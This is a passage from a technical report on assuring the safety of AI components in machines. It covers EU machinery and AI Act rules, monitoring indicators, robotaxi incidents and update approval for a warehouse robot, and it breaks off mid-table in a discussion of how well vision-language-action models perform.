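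Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, point out that neither the Machinery Regulation nor the EU's AI Act defines "self-evolving". The term could mean a component that keeps learning after sale, or any component whose behaviour developed through training. The difference matters because developers usually freeze a model before release, so it would fit only the second meaning. The warehouse robot's detector, for example, does not learn in the warehouse.

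The regulation's text gives some support to the narrow reading. Annex III, as quoted by IBF Solutions, requires manufacturers to consider hazards that might arise during the machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen model does not evolve after sale. Intertek (2025) prefers a wide reading, in which a system trained before release still counts if its behaviour results from that learning. Intertek tests and certifies products, so it would gain business from this reading, but there is also an independent argument for it. Few manufacturers would let a safety component retrain itself while people work nearby, so the narrow reading would cover almost no products. The reasons for requiring an outside assessor also apply to a frozen network, since its developers still cannot fully specify or inspect what it has learned.

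The European Commission has not settled whether a frozen safety model counts as self-evolving under the Machinery Regulation. It is preparing a legally non-binding guide to the regulation, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported in November 2026 that the Commission guide's editors had not yet agreed on the draft about AI safety functions. Until a court or the legislators decide otherwise, a manufacturer with a frozen safety model takes less legal risk by treating it as self-evolving. The manufacturer may then have to wait for an assessment, because there may be a shortage of notified bodies for AI-based safety systems, according to Locherer and colleagues.

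### Machinery and the AI Act

Until this summer, the same machine would also have had to meet the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems. The Act classes an AI system in a product as high-risk if the system is a safety component and the product must undergo third-party assessment. A safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list triggering a safe stop as one such purpose. Their example of a component whose failure would be dangerous is a system that saves fuel in a gas appliance but could cause a fire or a carbon monoxide leak if it malfunctioned.

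On 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the new provisions, which require the Commission to carry over the technical requirements for high-risk systems and the duties on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The European Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's proposal. In the meantime, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity.

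EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) sets out the case for the change to a single law. Two laws could have applied to the same anti-collision system, and a manufacturer might have needed one assessment for the AI component and another for the complete machine. A single law can also set requirements that take account of how machines work.

Writing in Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects to the change. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model failed. The AI Act would have imposed binding duties on matters such as data and quality management, and nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will transfer them. The ETUC adds that standards can fill in the details of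 a legal requirement but cannot replace one that is missing. It also argues that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicated work.

The ETUC has a good point about duplication. Locherer and colleagues describe how the AI Act would have added checks to the Machinery Regulation's assessment procedure, with a single declaration of conformity at the end. Manufacturers would have had to meet two sets of requirements, but not necessarily obtain two approvals.

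The ETUC's complaint about a two-year gap is weaker, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for other products, from August 2027 to August 2028. Machinery would therefore probably have had no binding high-risk requirements before August 2028 even if it had stayed under the Act. But the requirements would then have taken effect automatically, whereas now they depend on the Commission finishing its work on time. If it is late, the gap will extend past August 2028.

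The ETUC also fears that legislators will narrow the definition of a safety component until it excludes systems like the forklift's brakes. The definition adopted in July still covers them, because their purpose is to prevent injury. The lack of a definition for "self-evolving" could be a greater danger. If a frozen model does not count as self-evolving and nothing else in Annex I covers the machine, no third party has to assess it. The model would then not be high-risk under the AI Act, so the high-risk requirements due in 2028 would not apply to it either.

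### Aviation

An aircraft maker cannot approve its own design. In the EU, EASA examines the evidence and issues the certificate. As with machinery, the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to aircraft directly, but the Commission must take them into account when it makes aviation rules. The Omnibus extended that duty to seven more articles of the aviation law.

EASA has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the Act. They would first cover the areas of aviation that the Act names, and EASA expects it could later extend them to others. The proposal sets out what an applicant has to achieve, while ED-324, a draft method from SAE International and EUROCAE, would give engineers a way to achieve it. Its target date is 31 December 2026. Until it is finished, an applicant has to agree with EASA on what evidence will be enough for each project. This takes longer,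 but it involves the regulator before the design is complete. A machine builder, by contrast, may not meet its notified body until the product is nearly finished.

### The route for the warehouse robot

Suppose the manufacturer wants to sell the robot in the EU from spring 2027. The robot works indoors and is not a road vehicle, so it falls under the Machinery Regulation. The manufacturer can assess the brakes, wiring and most other parts itself, using harmonised standards where they exist. It decides to treat the person detector as self-evolving, even though its model is frozen, and applies to a notified body for an assessment.

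The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) advise that the notified body should assess only such a system when it is built into a machine. If the manufacturer instead bought the system from a company that sold it separately as a safety component, that company would need the assessment.

Locherer and colleagues describe three routes:

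- **Type examination.** The notified body examines a sample and its documentation, and the manufacturer then ensures that every later unit matches it. The certificate lasts for at most five years.
- **Full quality assurance.** The notified body assesses the manufacturer's quality management system.
- **Unit verification.** The notified body examines one individual product, which suits a machine built for a single customer.

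The manufacturer plans to build hundreds of identical robots, so it chooses type examination. Its main evidence is the detector's branch of the safety case, including the staged encounters. Locherer and colleagues find that notified bodies do not yet have an accepted, systematic way to assess such evidence. One body might accept 600 encounters per posture, while another might want more or want to choose the volunteers itself. The manufacturer should therefore agree on the test plan with the notified body before staging the 1,800 encounters.

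A notified body that looked only at the detector could approve it without noticing if the robot relied on it too often. The detector is allowed to miss one person in 200 only because the scanner and the chest-height sensor leave it to handle just one encounter in 100,000. If they left it one in 1,000, the same detector would allow 50 undetected dangerous approaches per million hours instead of 0.5. The manufacturer remains responsible for the whole robot, so it should give the notified body the part of the safety case that justifies the one-in-100,000 share, and ask it to record that share as a condition of the certificate.

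The manufacturer might avoid the notified body by leaving all protective braking to certified conventional sensors and using the detector only to slow the robot earlier. The detector could not override a sensor's command to stop. If the detector's failure endangered nobody, it would no longer be a safety component. The law therefore gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned components out of safety functions wherever a conventional sensor is adequate.

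If the manufacturer keeps the original design and obtains its certificate in spring 2027, the certificate could run until 2032. The Commission's new requirements are due in August 2028, and the Commission will have to decide how they apply to robots that are already certified. The manufacturer can prepare by keeping the records that the AI Act requires, including logs that show why the detector missed someone.

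## Tracking safety after release and approving changes

The warehouse robot's certificate can be valid for five years, but the evidence for it comes from tests done before release. In that time the site's shelves, lighting and staff will change, and the manufacturer will change the software. The manufacturer needs to know which claims in the safety case still hold, and what it must demonstrate again after each change.

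### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold that engineers attach to one claim in the safety case. UL 4600 requires SPIs, and *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) says they are meant to detect protective measures that do not work in operation. When a measurement crosses its threshold, engineers know which claim to doubt. A rise in the overall accident rate is much harder to trace to a claim, since worn brakes, a poor detector or busier aisles could each cause it.

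Take the robot's claim that only one encounter in 100,000 depends on the learned detector. At ten encounters an hour, that is one event per 10,000 hours, which the site's 50 robots accumulate in about five weeks. Whenever the detector reports someone in the robot's path whom neither certified sensor has registered, the robot saves the images, and an employee confirms that they show a person. If the claim is true and the events are independent, the number in 10,000 hours follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. The probability of four or more is then

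1 − e⁻¹ (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 0.019

Four events would therefore occur by chance about 2% of the time. That justifies an investigation but does not prove the claim false, especially since the manufacturer checks ten such periods a year and so has a 17% chance of at least one false alarm.

The threshold also often misses moderate changes. If the true rate has doubled, a five-week period will contain four or more events only 14% of the time. At the claimed rate, a full year would have ten events on average. A threshold of 18 events for the year would catch a doubled rate 70% of the time, with a false-alarm probability of 1.4%. The manufacturer can use the five-week period to catch sudden changes and the full year to catch gradual ones.

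The table lists some illustrative indicators for the robot.

| Claim | Measurement | Threshold | Likely causes of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One encounter in 100,000 depends on the detector | Encounters in which only the detector reports the person | 4 in 10,000 hours | Goods moved to lower shelves, or a dirty chest-height sensor |
| The detector misses at most one ordinary encounter in 1,000 | People whom the scanner registers but the detector reports late or never | About 120 in 100,000 encounters | New clothing, dirt on the lens or a faulty update |
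| The robot brakes at 1.5 m/s² or more | Deceleration in every emergency stop | One stop below 1.5 m/s² | A wet floor, worn brakes or an overload |
| The robot works only at 200 lux or more | Time spent moving below 200 lux | Any | A failed lamp or a faulty light sensor |

All four are leading indicators, which can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Injuries are a lagging indicator. The fleet would need ten years to run the million hours in the robot's collision claim, so waiting for accidents would take too long. TRL, a British transport research company, recommends that regulators combine both kinds, because a single measure based on accident statistics is not enough.

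If all three sensors miss a worker, the log has no record of it, and the first two indicators leave it out. The manufacturer therefore still needs near-miss reports from staff, and overhead cameras in a few aisles to check how much the logs leave out.

### Uber and Cruise

Koopman (2021) gives an example of claims that engineers can monitor this way. The claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians depends on three others: that it detects them, steers around them when it can, and stops when it can't. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that such a list can omit the step that fails.

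On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid braking for false alarms. The human operator, who was the last safeguard, was looking at her phone.

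The Tempe crash disproved two claims, that the software could predict where a detected person would go and that an operator would take over if it could not. Uber could have monitored both before the crash by counting how often an object's classification changed during an approach and measuring how long operators looked away from the road. After the crash, Uber removed the delay before emergency braking, made the software keep an object's past positions, and put a second operator in each car.

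On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car then pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about six metres. The failed claim was that pulling over after a minor collision reduces risk, which is untrue if someone is under the car. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car would stay put after a collision like this one. The company later paid a penalty because its first reports to NHTSA had omitted the dragging, and a manufacturer's indicators are of little use to a regulator when such important facts are left out.

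No statistical threshold would have helped with Cruise's claim, because the first event was already a disaster. For such claims, one event is enough to reopen the safety case, and engineers have to look for harmless precursors, such as any movement soon after contact with an unidentified object. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) observe in *Rise of the machines* that the two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes, although they may not be typical of crashes involving such vehicles.

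### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's robotaxis stopped, but in autumn 2025 some drove on before the bus had finished loading. Waymo explains the cause in a filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had an older feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

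The failure came from combining the old feature, which had not caused it before, with the new prediction method, which may well have been better on average. Engineers can miss such failures if they retest only the part they changed.

Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and on 30 October the company decided to deploy a fix outside its normal release schedule. The fix reached the last car on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. At NHTSA's October figure of two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour, so crash statistics would not have revealed it.

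The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, according to the NHTSA email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). This would have narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) until Waymo had shown that its fix worked. Waymo declined, saying that its cars now performed better around school buses than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

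Violations continued after the December recall. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes the incident and notes that five other vehicles also passed the bus. The recall had corrected how the cars' software handled the risk of obstructing buses, which had nothing to do with the assistant's mistake. The claim that a car stays stopped for a loading bus also depended on the accuracy of remote staff, so the safety case needed evidence of their accuracy too.

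On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified occurred after Waymo said it had finished the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

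Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the period after the fix was several times longer, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the rate had dropped. Waymo's figure counts citations, which a car receives only if somebody records the violation and pursues it. A useful indicator would be the number of illegal passes per loading bus that the cars met. The same rate for human drivers would test Waymo's claim that its cars do better. School Bus Fleet reports that humans committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations in Austin in one school year, but humans also drive most of the cars.

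Waymo responded faster to two later problems. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a 40 mph road detected flood water it might be unable to cross, slowed down, but still drove in. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to bar its cars from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. The recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers software dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may already have existed for four years. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. NHTSA (2026) records that the company again restricted where the cars could drive while it worked on a permanent remedy. A restriction is usually the quickest safe response, because a company can impose it before it understands the fault.

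### A fleet's crash record

Indicators show whether particular claims hold, but not whether a fleet injures fewer people than the traffic it replaces. The largest comparison comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The comparison counts every crash of a given severity, regardless of who was at fault.

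| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo crashes, and number expected of humans | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 and 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 and 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 and 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The crash counts are derived from the differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts, with the human rates taken as exact, so they reflect chance variation but not errors in the human rates.

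Waymo compares its cars with human drivers using police records from the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the 32% of such crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

The baseline is the average driver, not a careful and competent one. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data needed to calculate a rate for attentive, sober drivers. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, which is only a guess, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. Streetsblog USA (2026) criticises the human standard as far too low. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) offers a partial check by summarising an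 insurance study over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

Teoh and colleagues, at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans. The 68% reduction has an interval of roughly 60% to 76%, calculated like those in the table.

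The judgement about calling the police is subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree or all three had to discuss the case. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few miles. Differences in how often people report crashes could explain part of this variation. The study relied on Waymo for mileage data and could not compare other companies because they publish little or none. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every report will become impractical as fleets grow. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports their conclusion that federal monitoring is inadequate for a large expansion.

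Across the five areas combined, there is now strong evidence that Waymo has fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Even at the unfavourable end of the interval, the human baseline would have to be more than six times too high for Waymo to be no better. In Atlanta alone, Waymo had no such crash, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the same distance, so a fleet that crashed at the human rate would have had a 15% chance of the same result.

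Deaths are harder to assess because Waymo's most severe category combines them with serious injuries. At the national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, 271.3 million miles of human driving would involve about 3.3 deaths. A fleet with the same death rate would have about a 4% chance of no deaths over that distance and a 16% chance of at most one, so a single death would leave the comparison inconclusive. The national rate is also only a rough guide, because it includes freeways and country roads. The fall in serious injuries suggests that deaths have fallen too, since similar collisions cause both, but the mileage is still too low to estimate by how much.

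Waymo changed its software many times over the 271.3 million miles, so only some of those miles reflect the software now on the road. To show from its own record that it causes fewer serious-injury crashes than humans do, a single release would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash. That would take the fleet seven weeks at two million miles a week. Waymo therefore uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and checks that decision against the crash record afterwards.

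### Approving an update

Suppose the robot's developers have retrained the person detector so that it finds more people in winter clothing. The manufacturer can approve the new version in six steps:

1. **Trace the change.** Engineers list every claim that depends on the detector, including claims about other parts that use its output. The speed controller is one of these, because a change in reported distances alters when the robot brakes. At Waymo, the priority-vehicle feature belonged on such a list.
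2. **Repeat the old tests.** The team runs both versions on the same recorded encounters and compares them case by case, since a better total can hide new misses.
3. **Run new tests.** The developers may have learned from the old encounters, so a separate team stages 600 new ones for each posture, with new volunteers. The monitors also need recalibrating, because their limits came from the old detector's errors.
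4. **Run the new version silently.** The robots carry both versions, but only the old one controls the brakes. Staff review the cases in which the two disagree. This exposes the new version to real encounters without relying on it, but does not show how people would react to a robot that brakes at different moments.
5. **Release it to a few robots.** The manufacturer sets the thresholds for withdrawing the update beforehand, and keeps the old version ready to reinstall.
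6. **Revise the safety case.** The team records which evidence is new and which it has kept, and asks the notified body whether the certificate still applies.

A limited release reliably catches only large defects. Five robots working 40 hours a week for four weeks encounter people 8,000 times, and the detector is expected to miss about eight of them. If the manufacturer stops the release at 15 misses, it would almost certainly catch a tripled miss rate, but it would catch a doubled one only 63% of the time. Fewer than one in ten such trials would include an encounter in which somebody depended on the detector, so the manufacturer has to rely on the staged tests for those encounters.

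How much the manufacturer has to repeat depends on the change.

| Change | What to test again | What evidence can stay |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector, same camera | All detector tests and monitor limits | Scanner, brakes and encounter rates |
| New camera or lens | Detector and monitors on new images, and position errors | Scanner and brakes |
| Heavier load | Braking, separation distance and the force of contact | Detector results, if the required distance does not grow |
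| New warehouse | Encounter rates, light, floor, clothing and the share that depends on the detector | Hardware tests, and staged tests that match the new staff and shelves |
| Security patch elsewhere on the computer | Identical outputs on stored images, and reaction time | Nearly everything, if both checks pass |

Old evidence remains valid if the part it describes has not changed, the operating conditions match those in which it was collected, and no indicator has contradicted it. The manufacturer must check all three. A detector with identical weights can still fail to meet a safety claim if another program slows the computer, because a longer reaction time means the robot has to detect people from farther away.

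Engineers may also want to give partial weight to evidence from an earlier version. A new detector that shares most of its training data with the old one will probably behave similarly, but developers find it hard to say how similarly. The amount of testing saved depends on that judgement, as in Zhao and colleagues' example of a vehicle moving to a second city. A manufacturer that cannot justify a figure for the similarity should treat the old results as a reason to expect success, but not count them towards the testing the new detector needs.

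### Extending the operating envelope

Suppose the warehouse wants to use an aisle lit at only 150 lux, below the ODD's limit of 200. The camera would need an exposure of about 27 milliseconds instead of 20, and a worker crossing two metres ahead would be blurred across 12 pixels instead of nine. The manufacturer can extend the limit in stages:

1. It changes one limit at a time. If it allowed dimmer light and forklifts in the same month, it could not tell which of them had caused a breach.
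2. It repeats the hazard analysis for the new condition and its combinations. Kneeling workers in dark jackets may be visible at 200 lux but not at 150.
3. It collects images and stages encounters at 150 lux, with the most tests near the new limit.
4. It opens one aisle to a few robots at 0.5 m/s, where the detector needs to work at only 1.34 m.
5. It keeps separate indicators for the new light range and decides beforehand how many encounters without a breach it requires. In the fleet's average, a tenfold miss rate in 1% of encounters would appear as an increase of only 9%.
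6. It raises the speed or opens more aisles only after tests at the longer detection distance. After any breach, the robots return to the last approved limits.

Evidence from the old operating envelope applies to the new one only where the new condition makes no difference. The scanner produces its own light, so its test results still apply at 150 lux. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, and a good record on city streets is weak evidence of safety in a closed construction zone on a freeway.

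Expanding what the robots are permitted to do should be a slow process, but staff should be able to restrict it quickly. For example, a shift leader should be able to close an aisle to the robots immediately, without proving that anything is wrong. The manufacturer then has to record the closure and find out why it was necessary, or the restriction may lapse when the next shift starts.

### Learning during operation

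A robot could instead adjust its own detector after every encounter. Developers of safety functions generally avoid this, and the draft aviation method and ISO/IEC TR 5469 both assume that a learned component stops learning before release.

One reason is that a test of 600 encounters supports a claim only about the version tested, and a detector that changes every day is soon a different version. If fifty robots learned separately, each would have its own detector with only about 20,000 encounters a year, and the manufacturer could no longer combine their results. Investigators would also struggle to reproduce an accident unless every robot stored each version of its detector.

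The robot also lacks reliable feedback. When the detector misses a worker who steps aside in time, the robot gets no signal that it made a mistake, and it may learn to treat similar images as empty aisles. It would get a clear correction only after a collision or when another sensor had detected the worker, but the most important cases are those the other sensors also miss.

Freezing the detector also has a drawback, because its surroundings keep changing. If the staff get new jackets in October and the next update comes in March, the detector will run all winter without having been trained on those jackets. The usual compromise is to collect images during operation, have people label them, retrain the detector elsewhere and release it through the six steps above. Until the update is ready, the manufacturer can issue high-visibility vests to wear over the jackets or lower the robots' speed.

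Some adaptation is easier to justify. A robot can learn which aisles are quiet and plan its routes accordingly, as long as its protective functions do not rely on those aisles being empty. It can also estimate its braking performance from recent stops and drive more slowly when the estimate falls. If the estimate is capped at the performance engineers measured before release, an error can make the robot drive more slowly than necessary but cannot raise its speed above the approved limit.

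## Making validity claims for general-purpose models

The warehouse robot's person detector does one job, so its manufacturer can define a miss and test for it. But people can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything, whether they are typing to a language model or instructing a robot that runs a vision-language-action model (VLA). Nobody can test every request in advance, so some researchers try to predict whether the model will handle each new request correctly.

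### Predicting success on a single task

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates predictability with six imaginary self-driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5%. One system's results depend on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so an owner can avoid the journeys on which each would fail. Two others fail in no simple pattern, so an owner who knows their average performance still cannot tell which journeys to avoid.

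The paper calls the conditions in which a system should work its "validity envelope". This is the largest set of cases in which average performance reaches a chosen level and a predictor's average error stays below a chosen limit. The performance requirement is necessary because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. Engineers write an operational design domain (ODD) before release, whereas here a second model estimates the chance of success for each request and rejects those below a threshold. This second model works like a runtime monitor that can act before the main model produces any output.

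The best-developed predictor is ADeLe, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built for language models. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that *Nature* published the work in April 2026. ADeLe has three steps:

1. A language model rates each task on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the task is. The scales run from 0 to "5 or more", and the written rubrics are clear enough for people to apply too.
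2. The researchers run the model under test on 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
3. They train a simple classifier to estimate the probability of success from a task's ratings and from how easy the answer is to guess.

Comparing a model's abilities with a task's demands on each scale can explain why the model is likely to fail, which a benchmark average can't do. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

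Zhou and colleagues measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Averaged over 15 language models, with more weight on the stronger ones, ADeLe scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. The predicted probabilities were also close to the observed success rates, differing on average by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. Most of the decline on new benchmarks came from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

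Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the method as predicting performance on new tasks with "~88% accuracy". The 2025 paper reports 0.88 for GPT-4o, but that figure is an AUROC on familiar tasks. If Microsoft means the same figure, its wording overstates the result.

### How far such predictions can support a safety claim

Even with a good AUROC, meeting a strict error limit can require rejecting almost all tasks. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of tasks, and a predictor of its success has an AUROC of 0.84, with scores for successes and failures that are normally distributed with equal variance. To keep errors among the accepted tasks to 5%, the user has to reject about half of all tasks. Keeping them to one in 200, the limit for the robot's detector, requires rejecting about 97%.

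Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple predictors of its errors and measured the share of questions each pair could accept within a given error limit. The best pairs did well with a limit of one error in five. The share fell sharply at one in ten and was close to zero for every predictor below one in 20. Results were worse on a benchmark the predictors had not been trained on. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best answered only about 75% of the questions correctly. Newer models make fewer errors, so the acceptable share should now be larger, but someone still has to measure it for each model and use.

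Ability scores can also help predict how AI agents perform on programming tasks. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, treat an agent as a language model plus a scaffold, meaning the tools and prompts around it. They estimate the chance of success as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_m + θ_s − β)))

where θ_m is the language model's ability, θ_s the scaffold's contribution and β the task's difficulty. For a new combination of a known model and a known scaffold, the AUROC was about 0.93. It was 0.76 to 0.84 for new tasks within a benchmark and 0.67 to 0.74 for an entirely new benchmark. The method cannot handle a model or scaffold absent from its data.

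Ge and colleagues estimate difficulty partly from each task's reference solution and tests, which a user with a new request doesn't have. One version of their predictor scored 0.71 to 0.79 on new tasks with only the problem statement, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 with all of its inputs. Their method therefore suits people who design benchmarks better than people who must decide whether to trust an agent with a new request.

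A model's behaviour depends on its tendencies as well as its abilities. It may be able to recognise a dangerous instruction and still tend to obey it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) measures such tendencies, which it calls propensities. More ability always helps, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. In one example, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest average value, $15, and a model that is too cautious or too reckless will not choose it. Combining propensities with abilities predicted results better than either did alone. But the study used deliberately easy questions about four propensities, such as risk aversion and answering beyond one's knowledge, and did not test obedience to dangerous instructions.

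A safety claim also requires a minimum level of each necessary ability. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) instead weights each ability by its importance to a job. The resulting score measures a model's overall fit, "not whether it clears a fixed demand threshold". A robot's model could score well for tidying because it reads labels and plans efficiently, even if its spatial reasoning is poor. ADeLe provides little evidence about spatial reasoning, because most of its benchmarks don't require it. Microsoft mentions robots and other embodied systems as a possible extension.

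### A complete claim and an incomplete one

Suppose the manufacturer adds an arm and a VLA to the warehouse robot so that staff can tell it to "tidy the aisle". The table uses illustrative figures to compare the detector's claim with an attempt at the same claim for the VLA. The detector's claim applies at full speed, and the slower driving in dimmer light needs a separate claim.

| Part of the claim | Person detector | VLA told to "tidy the aisle" |
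|---|---|---|
| Performance | Of the people in the robot's path whom both certified sensors miss, it fails to report at most one in 200 before the gap falls below 3.27 m | Blank: nobody has defined a tidy aisle or listed the dangerous ways to produce one |
| Conditions | Dry, level aisles at least 2.5 m wide; 300 to 1,000 lux without direct sun; people in vests who lean, bend or kneel | Partial: floor, light and width, but not every object, arrangement and wording |
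| Confidence | 95% for each posture, from 600 encounters with 600 different people and no miss | Blank: no defined set of tasks from which to draw a sample |
| Period | Twelve months | Twelve months, if the supplier freezes the model |
| Monitor | Light sensor, image monitor, camera self-test and a count of the people only the detector reports | Partial: certified sensors detect most people, but nothing reliably detects a harmful choice of action |
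| Fallback | Slow to 0.5 m/s or brake fully | Partial: the wheels can stop, but the arm may be holding a heavy box above someone |
| What voids it | A new camera, lens, detector version or type of work clothing; misses above the limit | Partial: a new model, camera or gripper, but nobody can list the tasks that would void it |

The performance field is the hardest to fill in. Staff could inspect each aisle afterwards and grade the result, but an aisle can look tidy even if the robot swung a box past somebody's head or removed a wedge that was holding a rack upright. The manufacturer would have to list the dangerous errors before setting a limit on them, and that list depends on what people leave in the aisles. Yu and colleagues had a somewhat easier problem with SimLingo, because a driving instruction such as "overtake" at least names a manoeuvre.

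The confidence field also has no meaning without a defined set of tasks. Six hundred successful trials in one aisle support a claim only about similar trials in that aisle. The margins from conformal prediction have the same limitation.

Long tasks add another difficulty, because the chance of failure grows with each step. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the CALVIN benchmark, in which a robot must complete a chain of five instructions and may attempt each one only after succeeding at the one before. A robot with an independent 95% chance of success at each step would finish five steps 77% of the time. If tidying an aisle took twenty steps, the same robot would finish only 36% of the time. Errors may also carry over, because a badly placed box becomes part of the scene for the next step.

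### VLAs under changed conditions

Even the conditions that a manufacturer can specify may affect a VLA more than expected. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, on which many models succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven features of these tasks, such as the camera position, the lighting and the wording of the instruction, and tested ten models. When the arm's starting position changed, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% on the original tasks to 37.2%, and π0's fell from 94.2% to 6.6%.

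Newer models have improved, but unevenly. The table adds MCF-Proto, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), and the world-action model from *ΔWAM* (2026), which predicts how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. The teams trained their models differently, so comparisons between columns are rough.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | π0 (2025) | MCF-Proto (May 2026) | ΔWAM (October 2026) |
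|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 69.7% | 60.9% |
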